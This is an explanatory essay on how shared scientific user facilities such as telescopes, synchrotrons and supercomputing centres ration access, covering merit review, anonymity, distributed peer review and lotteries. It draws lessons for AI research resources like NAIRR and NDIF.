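# Shared scientific user facilities as models for allocating AI research infrastructure

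## What is a shared scientific user facility, and what does it ration?

A user facility is a research installation that its owner runs for outside scientists, who get access under published rules. Most large telescopes, supercomputing centres and synchrotrons (ring-shaped particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays) work this way, as do some genome-sequencing laboratories. A single university can rarely afford such an installation or keep it in full use. Many groups therefore share it, and somebody has to decide who uses it, for how long, and what they owe in return.

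The US Department of Energy (DOE) supports 27 of these installations, which serve nearly 39,000 users a year according to the *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. The DOE Office of Science, which funds basic research, defines the term more strictly, as a federally sponsored research facility that meets six conditions.

1. It is open to all interested users, whatever their nationality or employer.
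2. Merit review of the proposed work determines who gets its resources.
3. Users pay nothing for work they intend to publish openly, and the full cost of proprietary work.
4. It gives users enough resources to work safely and efficiently.
5. It supports a formal organisation that represents the users.
6. Its capability does not compete with one that the private sector already offers.

Other public programmes follow the same general model with some different terms. ACCESS, which gives researchers time on computing systems funded largely by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), accepts only project leaders who work in the United States or, in rare cases, at an American institution's campus abroad.

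Two American programmes now offer AI researchers something similar. One is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a partnership of public agencies and companies, led by NSF, that connects US researchers and educators with computing time, data, AI models and training. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024, and in September 2026 the agency committed $35 million over five years to an operations centre that should turn the pilot into a lasting service (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

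Northeastern University set up the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) with a $9 million grant from NSF. NDIF keeps large open-weight models (AI models whose learned parameters anyone can download) running on a supercomputer in Illinois, and researchers connect remotely to examine or change what happens inside them. Access is free, but researchers need a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

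In *NNsight and NDIF*, NDIF's creators (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) point to fields that opened new lines of research by pooling money for "shared research instruments, databases, and facilities", and propose that AI researchers do the same for running large models. They make the comparison in passing and do not specify which facility's rules to copy. The choice matters because an observatory and a genome database ration very different things.

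NDIF gives researchers access to model internals. A language model is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers set by training. Activations are the intermediate values the chain produces as it turns a particular input into an output. Gradients measure how much the output would shift if one of those numbers changed slightly. Customers of a commercial chatbot can only send text and receive text. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues that requires access to internals, a researcher gives a small version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, the words "The truth is the", sets three activations in one layer to 10, and finds that the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

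Of the two programmes, NDIF probably comes closer to meeting DOE's sixth condition. Many companies rent out graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, so part of what NAIRR gives away is also sold commercially, though some of those companies contribute resources to it. NDIF lets researchers examine models' internals, which commercial chatbot services do not offer. Still, a researcher with enough money could rent the hardware and load an open-weight model without NDIF's help.

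### Time instead of money

A facility awards an allocation, which is a stated amount of time, computing or access for a project. An allocation usually expires, and unlike a grant, which is money, it can't be used to pay a student or anyone else. One of the two principles in the *User Access Policy* of NSLS-II, a synchrotron on Long Island, is that every proposal receives a finite amount of beam time for a limited period.

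Many facilities therefore expect users to have funding from elsewhere. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* stated that the programme supplied only infrastructure and that applicants should already have research funding. ACCESS is less strict. It lets researchers hold one allocation without a grant, and those with several grants may hold one for each.

The split also changes what reviewers assess. ACCESS reviewers judge a project's intellectual merit only if no earlier panel has done so. If a merit-reviewed grant already supports the project, they ask whether the methods suit the question, whether the planned computations are necessary and sufficient, and whether the project will use the machine efficiently.

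Some allocations come as credits, which are closer to ration coupons than to cash. ACCESS awards them to most projects, and the project leader exchanges them at posted rates for time on a particular machine. The machine's operator can refuse an exchange, nobody can move credits from one project to another, and a project forfeits any credits left when it ends. The NAIRR Pilot also offers credits with commercial AI providers, alongside graphics processors and datasets.

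### Free if the results are public

Users who will publish their results usually get time at a facility free, while those who want to keep their results to themselves pay what the time costs. SLAC, a DOE laboratory in California with two X-ray facilities, offers outside institutions a standard agreement for each case and allows no changes to the wording of the one for free use (SLAC, *DOE Non-Proprietary User Agreement Required to Access National User Facilities*, 2022). SLAC may still charge users who get free time for supplies that an experiment needs.

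Rights in the results also depend on whether the user pays, on the reasoning that taxpayers built the machine and should get either the knowledge or their costs back. When access is free, the US government keeps a royalty-free licence for its own non-commercial use of data and inventions from the work. According to DOE, users who pay the full cost keep their technical data private and own their inventions, with limited exceptions.

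It is less clear how binding the duty to publish is. DOE's definition depends on whether the user *intends* to publish. The Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron near Chicago, calls publication an "expectation" in its *Concepts, Definitions, and Help*, while SLAC tells its users they are obligated to publish. A facility can hardly verify an intention when someone applies, and some experiments fail and leave nothing worth publishing.

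ACCESS does not support proprietary or confidential work, even for a fee. Researchers at companies may apply, but they must be prepared to publish. NDIF asks for less, only a citation in any paper that used the service and an email telling the team about the paper.

### Rivalry, perishability and divisibility

Three properties of a resource explain much of why the rules differ so widely between facilities. A resource is rival if one person's use prevents another's. It is perishable if unused capacity cannot be saved for later. It is divisible if an operator can split it into small pieces that are each still useful.

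| Resource | Does one use prevent another? | Does unused capacity vanish? | How finely does it divide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope hour | Yes, for the most part | Yes | Down to the exposure that the target needs |
| Beamline shift | Yes, on that beamline | Yes | Coarsely, often in blocks of hours |
| GPU-hour | Yes | Yes | Very finely |
| Genome sequence | No | No | Anyone can copy all or part of it |
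| Loaded AI model | Only when demand is high | The machine time does; the model does not | Into fractions of a second, once the whole model is in memory |

A telescope generally points at one patch of sky at a time, and an observatory cannot save a clear night for later. But any number of astronomers can work on archived data at once, including those who failed to win telescope time.

An X-ray source's engineering determines how much one team's use limits another's. A beamline is a channel that carries X-rays from the accelerator to an experiment. At DOE's four ring-shaped sources, many beamlines run simultaneously and independently, whereas at SLAC's Linac Coherent Light Source, a straight accelerator, they take turns, according to the DOE Office of Science's *User Statistics Collection Practices, FY 2026* (2025). The Advanced Photon Source allocates time in eight-hour shifts, presumably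 partly because teams need time to mount and align their samples. Staff time can also be scarce. Most instruments at DOE's Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory need staff support and so are available ten hours a day, five days a week.

A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor. Much like a telescope hour, it is unavailable to others when one user takes it and lost if nobody does. GPU time is far easier to divide among users, but operators do not always want to divide it. DOE requires its two largest supercomputing centres to reserve much of their capacity for jobs that each use more than 20% of the machine, presumably because smaller jobs can run elsewhere.

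Unused machine time cannot be saved, which is a particular problem in computing because a project may hold a year's worth of hours and put off using them. If many projects wait, the machine sits idle in the autumn and is overloaded by spring. One DOE programme for large computing projects therefore takes back unused hours, on a schedule given in the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. A project that has used less than 10% of its allocation by 1 November 2026 loses a quarter of its unused balance. For example, a project that has used 8,000 of its 100,000 hours loses 23,000. If it runs nothing more by 1 March 2027, it loses half of the remaining 69,000. At LCRC, a smaller computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, all unused time expires at the end of each quarter under the centre's *Allocation Request Policy*.

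Producing a genome sequence raises these problems, but using the finished file does not. The Joint Genome Institute, a DOE facility in Berkeley, puts most sequencing requests through peer review because its laboratory can process only so many samples, while tens of thousands of outside scientists use its data portals. The difficulty with data is getting it released, because the team that produced a dataset may prefer to keep it to itself for a while.

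A loaded AI model is an unusual shared resource. Its weights are a file, and anybody can copy that file if the model is open-weight. Running the model is harder. Just loading one with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors, which means many processors across several machines. On an ordinary research supercomputer, each group gets its own machines and loads its own copy, so ten groups studying the same model would hold ten copies in memory. NDIF instead lets many users send tasks, some lasting a fraction of a second, to one copy. Gaulin reported in *Argonne National Laboratory Launches Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science* that Argonne has also begun to offer scientists shared access to models that run on its supercomputers.

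Another user of a loaded model therefore has almost no effect on the others until traffic reaches a certain level, above which everybody waits. Two kinds of rivalry remain even when traffic is light. Memory is finite, so keeping one model loaded may mean leaving another out. And a user who actually altered the weights would alter them for everyone else, so sharing works only if the service keeps users' experiments separate.

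### Three basic designs

Facilities have settled on three main ways of handling all this, and many combine them.

- Proposal review: applicants describe the work they want to do, experts rank the proposals, and the facility gives time to the best.
- Open queue: anybody with an account submits jobs, and software decides the order in which they run.
- Data-sharing duty: anybody may use the data, and the rules fall on the people who produce them, who must deposit them by some deadline.

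Review makes the most sense when one group's use of a resource leaves less for others and the resource is allocated in large pieces. A wrong choice then wastes a lot, and the effort of reviewing is small compared with the value of the time allocated. Review makes little sense for a task that lasts half a second. Supercomputing centres typically use review to decide how many hours a project gets and a queue to decide when its jobs run.

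### Oversubscription

The standard measure of scarcity is oversubscription, the amount requested divided by the amount available. Suppose a telescope has 1,000 hours available. If ten teams request 200 hours each and eighty request 25 each, the requests total 4,000 hours and the oversubscription is 4.

At the same ratio, the share of teams that succeed depends on the size of the projects the committee picks. If it picks five of the large projects, 5 of the 90 teams succeed, or about 6%, compared with 44% if it picks forty of the small ones. In practice the ratio and the success rate can be close. At ALMA, an array of radio dishes in Chile, requests exceed the available time more than sevenfold, and about 240 of roughly 1,700 proposals a year win time, or one in seven, according to Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024). Requests for the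 James Webb Space Telescope had reached about nine times the available time.

The ratio is also an unreliable measure of need because it counts what people request, and a team that expects a cut has a reason to request more. The NAIRR Pilot set no upper limit on requests, so a ratio computed from them would depend partly on applicants' restraint. Rejected researchers often reapply, so the ratio counts the same unmet demand in round after round, and it omits researchers who have given up.

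A facility with too many good requests can reject some or give everyone less. ACCESS often reduces awards for its largest projects. Its reviewers recommend an amount for each of these projects without considering how much capacity exists. If the total is considerably too high, a formula shrinks the awards, cutting large ones more than small ones and favouring projects with NSF grants. A computing project can often manage with less time by running fewer simulations. Telescope time is harder to reduce because a faint galaxy needs a certain length of exposure, and a quarter of that may show nothing, so an observatory mostly has to approve a request in full or reject it.

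## How do telescopes choose among proposals, and how reliable is the choice?

Most major observatories award time by reviewing proposals, and the James Webb Space Telescope has received more proposals at once than any other. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) manages the science programmes of Webb and the Hubble Space Telescope, and runs one competition a year for each. Astronomers submitted 2,930 proposals for Webb's fifth round, Cycle 5 (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*). STScI disqualified 75 of them for breaking rules, such as those on page limits, formatting and anonymity. Of the remaining 2,855, 2,568 were ordinary requests for a total of 99,782 hours of observing time, and most of the others proposed theoretical work or research on archived data.

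### One round at Webb

Which reviewers see a proposal depends mostly on how much time it requests.

| Size class | Hours requested | Reviewers | Awards | Hours awarded | Proposals per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Small | Up to 20 | External panels | 105 | 1,116 | 9.6 |
| Small | Over 20, up to 50 | Discussion panels | 70 | 2,409 | 14.2 |
| Medium | Over 50, up to 130 | Discussion panels | 40 | 3,054 | 11.3 |
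| Large | Over 130 | Executive committees | 10 | 1,430 | 11.1 |

The external panels never meet. Their 322 members grade proposals separately, and the proposals with the best grades go forward. In the 18 discussion panels, which have 191 ordinary members, members first grade the proposals alone. Only the top 30 to 35% by these preliminary grades reach the panel's meeting, where the panel discusses each proposal and grades it again. These meetings took place online over four days in February 2026. Two executive committees, one for our own galaxy and one for everything beyond it, do the same for the Large proposals but meet in person. Counting chairs, vice chairs and one at-large member, 550 people took part.

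The panels discussed none of the roughly 1,000 Very Small proposals and only about a third of the larger ones, so about four in five proposals were decided without discussion.

Each discussion panel starts with a provisional number of hours, proportional to the hours its proposals request, and carefully ranks enough of its best proposals to fill twice that number. The surplus presumably lets the panel skip a proposal that overlaps with another. Panels also adjust the final order for scientific balance. Because the starting hours depend on demand, nobody has to decide whether exoplanets deserve more time than black holes, but a field can gain time by requesting more.

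The committee recommends proposals to STScI's director, who makes the final decision. The director received the Cycle 5 recommendations on 5 March 2026, and STScI announced the results eight days later. It had accepted 254 proposals, about one in 11, and awarded them 8,009 hours of observing time, one for every 12.5 hours requested. STScI staff then check whether each accepted observation is technically feasible and whether Webb has already made it.

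### What the competition costs its applicants

Astronomers wrote 2,855 proposals, or 11.2 for every one that succeeded. If each proposal took a team 40 working hours in total, astronomers spent about 114,000 hours on them, or some 63 years of full-time work. That is about 450 hours per award, of which about 410 went into unsuccessful proposals. These time estimates scale in proportion to the assumed 40 hours.

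Reviewing probably takes less time than applying. If each of the 550 reviewers spent two full weeks, reviewing would take 44,000 hours, well under half of the applicants' total. Changes to the review process therefore affect only the smaller share of the hours, unless they also change how many people apply. Some of the work on rejected proposals is still useful, because teams can revise them and try again.

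### Hiding the applicants' names

Hubble and Webb now use dual-anonymous review, in which proposers and reviewers do not know each other's identities. The reform began with a study of Hubble's own records, *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (Reid 2014), which found that proposals led by men had a higher success rate in each of eleven consecutive rounds. The gap in any single round was small enough to be chance, but if men and women had equal chances of success, men would do better in all eleven rounds only about once in 2,000 times.

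The gap between men and women doesn't show that reviewers marked women down for being women. It was smaller among people with recent doctorates, and the panels' gender make-up did not seem to matter. *Gender-Related Systematics in the NRAO and ALMA Proposal Review Processes* (2016) points out that reviewers who favour famous names will also favour men wherever most of those names are men.

STScI tried making the lead scientist's name less prominent, but the gender gap persisted. It then invited Stefanie Johnson, a business professor at the University of Colorado, to observe the panels for Hubble's Cycle 25. Reid reports in *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* that Johnson and her student Jessica Kirk found no gender gap in the preliminary grades but the usual gap in the final results. They also noted that almost half of the panel discussions had turned to the people behind the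 proposal. Reviewers could see the names at both stages, so the gap seems to have come more from discussing the applicants than from seeing their names. This comparison of two stages is some of the better evidence on the question, though it covers only one round.

STScI anonymised Hubble's next competition, in 2018. *HST Cycle 34* (Jones, 2026) sets out the current rules for reviewers, which aim to take attention off the team and do not require its identity to be perfectly hidden. Applicants may cite their own earlier papers, but only as if somebody else had written them. Reviewers must not guess who is applying, and STScI staff can stop a discussion that turns to the team's identity. After the ranking, panels spend about 20 minutes reading statements of each recommended team's expertise, and can propose disqualifying a team that clearly could not do the work. They can't give the freed time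 to another proposal, so reviewers can't gain time for a proposal they prefer by objecting to a team. No proposal has been rejected at this stage in eight years. Either weak teams rarely write winning proposals or reviewers are reluctant to overturn a ranking they have just finished.

In the first anonymous round, in 2018, 12 of 138 proposals led by women succeeded (8.7%), against 28 of 351 led by men (8.0%). In the previous round, according to Reid, 6 of 46 proposals led by women in comparable size classes succeeded (13%), against 29 of 121 led by men (24%). The numbers are small enough that one fewer award to women would have made the 2018 rates equal, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the earlier one about one time in eight. The longer record is more persuasive. STScI's Christine Chen told Physics Today that Hubble's gender gap had fallen from about 5% to around 1%.

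The same article reports that students led 12% of Webb's successful proposals in 2023, compared with 1–2% before the reform. Webb has apparently used dual-anonymous review since its first regular competition, so the lower figure presumably comes from Hubble. If so, the two figures differ in telescope as well as review procedure.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of hiding names from everything else that changed at the time. The 2018 round took only larger observing proposals and major archive projects, and panels knew that STScI was watching for bias. Women and students may also have applied more often, or with more ambitious ideas, because they expected a fairer hearing. That would be a benefit of the reform, but not evidence that reviewers had changed. Sending the same proposals to two sets of panels, only one of which sees the names, would be more informative.

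### What the hours awarded on Webb can reveal

Williams (2026), in *An update to 'Allocating time on scientific platforms in outer space'*, looked for bias in Webb's first five rounds using a regression on 1,208 accepted programmes. The regression estimated how the hours awarded varied with each characteristic when the others were held constant. The lead scientist's gender made no detectable difference overall. Leads at American institutions received about 14% more time than others, and leads who had already led a Webb programme received about 19% more than those who had not. Each additional team member was associated with about 2% more time.

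The data cover only successful proposals, however, so they can't show whether some applicants had a better chance of winning than others. The hours awarded also depend heavily on the hours requested, so if experienced astronomers get more time, it may be because reviewers favour them or because they ask for bigger projects. Williams suggests that reviewers may recognise experienced applicants from the earlier programmes they cite. This is plausible, but his regressions cannot test it.

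In one of Williams's largest results, teams that gave up their exclusive access period, when only they may use the data, had about twice as many hours as teams that kept it. Programme size probably explains the openness, rather than the reverse, because Large programmes have no such period by default under STScI's *JWST Key Policies*. Consistent with this, Williams finds no significant link among programmes below the average size.

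He also finds that men had more time than women in studies of objects beyond our galaxy and less in studies of objects within it. Both differences are modestly statistically significant. With this many subgroups, a few such results would appear by chance, so the pattern needs to recur in later rounds before it means much.

### Making applicants review each other

Dual-anonymous review does not address the workload of reviewing. In *Telescope time without tears* (2009), Michael Merrifield, an astronomer with 113 applications to assess, and the mathematician Donald Saari complained that this work is shared unfairly, since some people avoid it and others do it so badly that no observatory asks them again. They proposed distributed peer review, which requires each applicant team to assess other applicants' proposals, so that the work falls on the people who create it.

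ALMA, the radio array in Chile, had good reason to try distributed peer review. By 2019 it needed 158 panel reviewers, three times as many as in 2011, and each assessed about 100 proposals. It first ran a pilot on 249 proposals, and most of the reviewers and lead scientists supported the method for smaller projects, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022). Since 2022 ALMA has used it for everything except its largest programmes (about 2% of proposals) and discretionary time, which the director may assign outside the regular review. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) describes the procedure.

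1. The lead scientist on each proposal names a member of the team, possibly a graduate student, as its reviewer.
2. Software assigns the reviewer ten proposals that suit their expertise, and arranges for every proposal to have ten reviewers. Nobody sees the applicants' names.
3. The reviewer ranks the ten from best to worst and writes comments on each. If the reviews do not arrive, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal, however good it is.
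4. Reviewers can then read each other's anonymous comments and revise their rankings. They change only 6.5% of them.
5. ALMA combines the individual ranks into one list, adjusting for differences between scientific categories.

In 2025, 1,106 people wrote 15,931 reviews through distributed review. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs several large telescopes in Chile, now uses this method for about half of its roughly 1,800 proposals a year, mostly the smaller ones. Panels still review the rest and, with fewer proposals to read, have more time to discuss each one.

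Because reviewers are judging their competitors, a reviewer could rank strong rivals low to help their own team. At ALMA this would achieve very little. Each reviewer sees ten of about 1,600 proposals, so even eliminating all ten would move their own proposal up by at most ten places. They can't do even that, because they must rank the ten in order, and pushing one rival down pushes another up. The tactic would work much better in a competition with thirty entrants. Collusion is a more serious concern. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who has advised both observatories, studies rings of researchers who manoeuvre to review each other's work at computer science conferences, where distributed review has been normal for decades.

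Careless reviewing may be the more common problem. ALMA penalizes reviewers who submit nothing, but not those who submit careless reviews. When ALMA asked reviewers to rate written comments in 2025, they rated most as adequate or better and 10% as low in quality. Since each proposal gets ten reviews, that is an average of one poor review per proposal.

Many astronomers dislike distributed peer review. "I have yet to meet someone who says distributed peer review is great," Meredith MacGregor of Johns Hopkins University told Physics Today. Critics object that graduate students may judge the work of senior scientists, that unusual projects may not get a knowledgeable reviewer, and that reviewers don't discuss the proposals. The observatories accept the last complaint. John Carpenter of ALMA says that discussion sometimes changes the mind of a reviewer who has misunderstood a proposal, and reading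 other reviewers' comments is a weak substitute if hardly anyone changes a ranking afterwards.

Ferdinando Patat, who heads ESO's office for observing programmes, argues that when applicants review each other's proposals, the large pool of reviewers makes it easier to match each proposal with an expert. He also says that in surveys, applicants rate junior reviewers' feedback at least as highly as senior reviewers'. At ALMA, Carpenter and Corvillón found that the quality of reviewers' comments did not depend on their career stage.

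Results were similar in a comparison of five years of distributed review with eight years of panels at ALMA, covering over 20,000 proposals. Under both systems, proposals led from Europe and North America did better than average, men and women did about equally well, and the top-ranked proposals covered 87% of ALMA's scientific keywords. Very experienced applicants had an advantage under panels but lost much of it under distributed review. Proposals requesting 40 to 50 hours did better than under panels, and those requesting under ten hours did worse. ALMA introduced dual-anonymous review at the same time as distributed review, so there is no way to tell which reform caused which change.

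Distributed review also made disagreement visible to applicants, because ALMA sends them all ten rankings. For about 26% of proposals, one reviewer ranked the proposal best of the ten they reviewed and another ranked it worst. If everyone ranked at random, this would happen to about 41% of proposals, so the reviewers do agree, though not very much. ALMA's panel members disagreed about as widely before they met, and discussion only partly narrowed their differences, but applicants never saw that disagreement.

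### Would another panel choose the same proposals?

Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, studied the reliability of ESO's choices using eight years of records on about 15,000 proposals and over 140,000 grades. Because ESO never gave the same proposals to two full panels, Patat used the grades that referees, usually six per proposal, gave independently before the panel met. Patat split the six into two groups of three and measured how far their lists overlapped.

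| Who is compared | Agreement on the top quarter | Agreement on the middle quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two single referees | 34% | 26–27% |
| Two groups of three | 43% | About 30% |
| Two panels of six (model) | 55% | 33% |

When one referee put a proposal in the top quarter, another referee on the same panel did the same only about a third of the time, and put it in the bottom quarter more than a sixth of the time. Groups of three referees agreed more often but still disagreed on more than half of their top choices. Even for the top tenth of proposals, which is close to Webb's acceptance rate, two groups of three agreed on only 22%.

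The figures for panels of six come from a model. Patat assumed that each proposal has a true grade, meaning the average that a very large number of referees would give it, and that each referee sees this grade plus some random error. The ratio that matters is

α = (spread of the referees' errors) / (spread of the true grades),

and a value of 1.7 fits ESO's data best. A single referee's error is therefore larger than the typical difference in merit between proposals. Averaging over *n* referees divides the error by the square root of *n*, so for a panel of six the ratio falls to 1.7/√6, or about 0.7. The gains then tail off. Two panels of 20 would still agree on only 70% of the top quarter.

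The model does well when checked against other data. For groups of three, it gives 45% agreement, close to the 43% that Patat measured. It also reproduces the result of an experiment at NIPS, an AI conference now called NeurIPS, whose organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees. Each committee accepted 43% of the papers that the other accepted, as the model predicts.

All of this describes grades given before discussion, so a full panel process might be more consistent, though how much more is uncertain. At ALMA, discussion reduced disagreement only somewhat, and a panel whose members agree after discussion may still disagree with another panel. ESO later cut from six to three the number of referees who grade each proposal before the meeting (*Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, 2020). In Patat's model, this change lowers the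 agreement between panels on the top quarter of proposals, before discussion, by about ten percentage points.

Review is still much better than chance. In the model, a panel of six places 64% of the truly best quarter of proposals in its own top quarter and only 1% in its bottom quarter. An applicant whose excellent proposal is rejected has a fair chance in the next round.

### Drawing lots for the middle

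If panels can barely distinguish proposals near the cut-off, facilities could choose among those proposals by lottery. Alison Hatt, who used to run user programmes at two DOE facilities, interviewed a dozen facility representatives for a study that the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in Berkeley, commissioned. She recommends coarser scores and a partial lottery, in which a facility accepts the best proposals, rejects the worst and draws lots among the rest. As of 2024 the facilities had not adopted the idea, but Hatt told Physics Today that they were more receptive than she had expected.

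Patat's results support part of her case. Panels agree on proposals in the middle quarters barely more often than chance, so a fine ranking there is mostly noise. But at a telescope that accepts one proposal in 11, the cut-off is far above the middle. The uncertain cases are all near the top, where panels agree somewhat more, and a lottery that included the middle quarters would let in many proposals with little claim to the time.

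Extending Patat's model to a case he did not consider gives an estimate of how much a lottery would lower the merit of the selected proposals. The assumptions are 100 proposals, nine awards, six referees per proposal, his error ratio of 1.7, and true grades and errors that both follow a bell curve. Merit is measured in standard deviations, a unit of spread, above the average proposal.

- If the facility takes the nine with the highest grades, the average winner is 1.48 standard deviations above the average proposal.
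- If it takes the top six and draws three from the next six, the average winner is at 1.46.
- If it takes the top four and draws five from the next twelve, the average winner is at 1.38.
- If it draws all nine at random, the average winner is at zero.

A narrow lottery thus loses about 2% of what review achieves, and a fairly wide one about 7%. In return, panels could skip the arguments over close calls, and no bias could affect the choice within the lottery group. This seems worthwhile if those arguments take up much of the meeting, but not if reviewers rely on discussion to catch serious mistakes, an effect the model leaves out.

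Patat mentions the philosopher Donald Gillies, who would prefer random selection because, he argues, reviewers as a group favour mainstream research and stifle new ideas. The model cannot test this because it defines merit as what a large crowd of referees would think, so any prejudice they all share is built into its measure of merit. Hatt's version of random selection would do little to address Gillies's concern either, since an unorthodox proposal that most reviewers dislike would never reach the draw.

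A partial lottery also wouldn't reduce the work of applying, and might increase it. Astronomers would still write 11 proposals for each award, and a team that could count on entering the lottery with a merely good proposal would have a reason to submit several. A facility that uses a lottery probably needs to limit the number of proposals per person.

### Proposals written with AI

Writing used to limit the number of proposals, because a team had to spend days on each one. With generative AI, a respectable draft takes much less work. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz do not attribute the record number of proposals in Cycle 5 to AI, but they ask applicants to be thoughtful about using it. They warn that the selection is "not a lottery" in which more entries mean better odds. Anecdotally, they add, the people who submitted the most proposals had none accepted.

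The anecdote is weaker evidence than it sounds. At Cycle 5's average success rate, someone who submitted ten proposals would have about a 40% chance of winning nothing. Because panels disagree so much, additional proposals of reasonable quality do improve an applicant's odds of winning at least one award. STScI has a better reason to ask applicants to concentrate on their best ideas, which is that a weak proposal has very little chance however many times it is submitted.

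STScI permits AI-assisted writing, but for Cycle 6 applicants must name the program they used and explain how they used it. Failing to disclose this, or citing papers that an AI system invented, means disqualification. Undisclosed AI prose is harder to detect than invented references, so the disclosure rule probably depends mostly on applicants' honesty. STScI also looks for submissions with nearly the same team, goals and targets, and may reject all of them.

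Reviewers may not upload proposals to any AI tool, because that would breach confidentiality. AI can therefore reduce the hours spent writing a proposal but not the hours spent reading it, which shifts the burden from applicants to reviewers.

Other funders face the same pressure. Grant applications have risen 57% since 2022, according to an Elsevier newsletter summarised in *Funding Forward* (Smith, 2026). The US National Institutes of Health and China's science ministry have gone further than STScI and barred applications that AI has substantially developed, while European funders require disclosure. It is unclear how much of the rise is due to AI, since tighter budgets would also lead people to apply more often.

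Webb's managers are now cutting back on panel discussion of proposals. Cycle 6, which closed to proposals on 30 September 2026, offers up to 7,700 hours, slightly fewer than Cycle 5, and STScI will announce the results in March 2027. Most Small proposals will go to external panels that do not meet, as Very Small ones already do, according to STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates*. Small and Very Small proposals made up over three-quarters of observing requests in Cycle 5, so unless the mix changes a lot, most proposals will not be discussed, even if their preliminary grades are excellent.

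STScI has so far avoided distributed review for Webb. Chen explained in 2024 that the institute wants to know its reviewers' expertise, and chooses discussion panellists carefully to keep out people who dominate or harass others. Finding enough volunteers has since become harder, and STScI has warned everyone who led a Cycle 6 proposal that they may have to review in Cycle 7 or find a teammate who will.

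## How do synchrotrons and supercomputing centres fit the review to the size of the request?

Synchrotrons and supercomputing centres lighten the review of small requests much more than Webb does. They offer several separate routes to time, called access modes, each with its own form, reviewers and share of capacity, so a researcher who needs one afternoon does not compete with a team that needs three years.

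Electrons circling in a synchrotron give off X-rays wherever magnets bend their path. Each beamline uses these X-rays for one technique or a few related ones. Biologists might use one beamline to work out a protein's structure while engineers at the next one image a crack in a turbine blade. Applicants therefore compete for time on a particular beamline, and popular beamlines may require a higher review score.

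### Routes to beam time

The Advanced Photon Source (APS) runs three cycles of experiments a year. *Comprehensive APS Beam Time Access Policy* (Vanni, 2025) describes its main access modes.

| Mode | What it is for | Who reviews it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid access | Urgent or one-off measurements | Beamline staff | One cycle |
| General user | Ordinary experiments | A panel of scientists, then an allocation committee | Up to two years, competing for time in each cycle |
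| Project status | Work that needs guaranteed time in every cycle | A panel, an advisory subcommittee and APS management | Up to two years |
| Partner user | Users who improve the facility in return for guaranteed time | A panel, an advisory subcommittee and APS management | Up to three years |
| Director's discretionary | Confidential work that a panel cannot judge | The deputy director for X-ray science | Up to two years |

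The Advanced Photon Source (APS) generally requires more people to agree before it makes a firmer promise of time. Within the general user mode, the review also varies by subject. Protein crystallography, which uses X-rays to find the structures of proteins and similar molecules, involves many short and fairly standard measurements. Two outside reviewers score each crystallography proposal, and APS averages their scores. For most other subjects, a panel meets to agree on a score.

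Rapid-access requests get the lightest review. Each APS beamline decides how much time to reserve for them, and its staff choose among them at any point in the cycle. When APS later reviews the beamline, it asks the staff to justify the scientific impact of that time. At Stanford's synchrotron, SSRL, a rapid proposal can request one to five shifts. Protein crystallographers there usually get access within a month, but on other busy beamlines a rapid proposal may struggle to get time unless reviewers rate it very highly, according to SSRL's *Proposal Deadlines*.

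The Advanced Light Source (ALS) announced that it does not plan to take new general proposals in March 2027, because there would be too little time to complete them before it shuts down for an upgrade, which is expected no earlier than October 2027. Its rapid-access route will stay open for urgent work and for experiments that fit in a single cycle.

A block allocation lets several groups pool their short requests in one proposal. SSRL accepts such proposals from groups that share a university or other affiliation. They are limited to four beamlines and to measurements that use existing standard equipment. The groups get time more regularly and can decide late which samples to bring, which helps when nobody knows whose crystals will be ready. Reviewers read one proposal instead of many, but they give up some control over which samples the groups measure.

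Partner users get guaranteed time in return for contributing something to the facility, such as a new instrument that everyone can later use. APS gives partners up to 30% of the time on any one beamline and subtracts their share before the general competition begins. ALS has two similar arrangements. An Approved Program gets an assured percentage of time for a few years if its science is well above the general standard. A Participating Research Team helps pay for, build or run a beamline, typically on a three-year term.

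Once a beamline at NSLS-II is running normally, at least 50% of its user time must go to general, block and rapid proposals combined, while partners may receive up to 35% and staff may assign up to 15% at their discretion, according to NSLS-II's *Beam Time Allocation*. These percentages exclude the time staff need to maintain and upgrade the beamline, which can be most of the total when a beamline is new.

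Facilities use discretionary time for different purposes. APS limits its director's share to 5% of a beamline's time and uses it very rarely, mainly for proprietary or classified work whose proposers can't disclose enough for a panel to review. According to the Advanced Light Source's user policy, its director typically uses the time for short trials and may also use it to help users who lost time to a breakdown. At SSRL, the director can give 6 to 18 shifts to students finishing a thesis or to users testing a new idea.

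The APS rules have one big exception to the pattern of more review for more time. Members of institutions that built and run their own beamlines there can submit five-year proposals without going through the outside panels. An advisory committee looks at how well they used the time when it reviews the beamline as a whole. This is reasonable if the institutions would not have paid for the beamlines otherwise, but it lets institutions with enough money avoid the competition.

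### One review, several visits

A general user proposal at APS or ALS usually stays valid for two years. The team has to file a new time request for each cycle, but nobody reviews the science again. One review can therefore support up to six requests at APS and four at ALS, which runs two cycles a year. Panels at NSLS-II recommend a maximum number of shifts for both the coming cycle and the proposal's lifetime, which limits how much time a team can get from one review.

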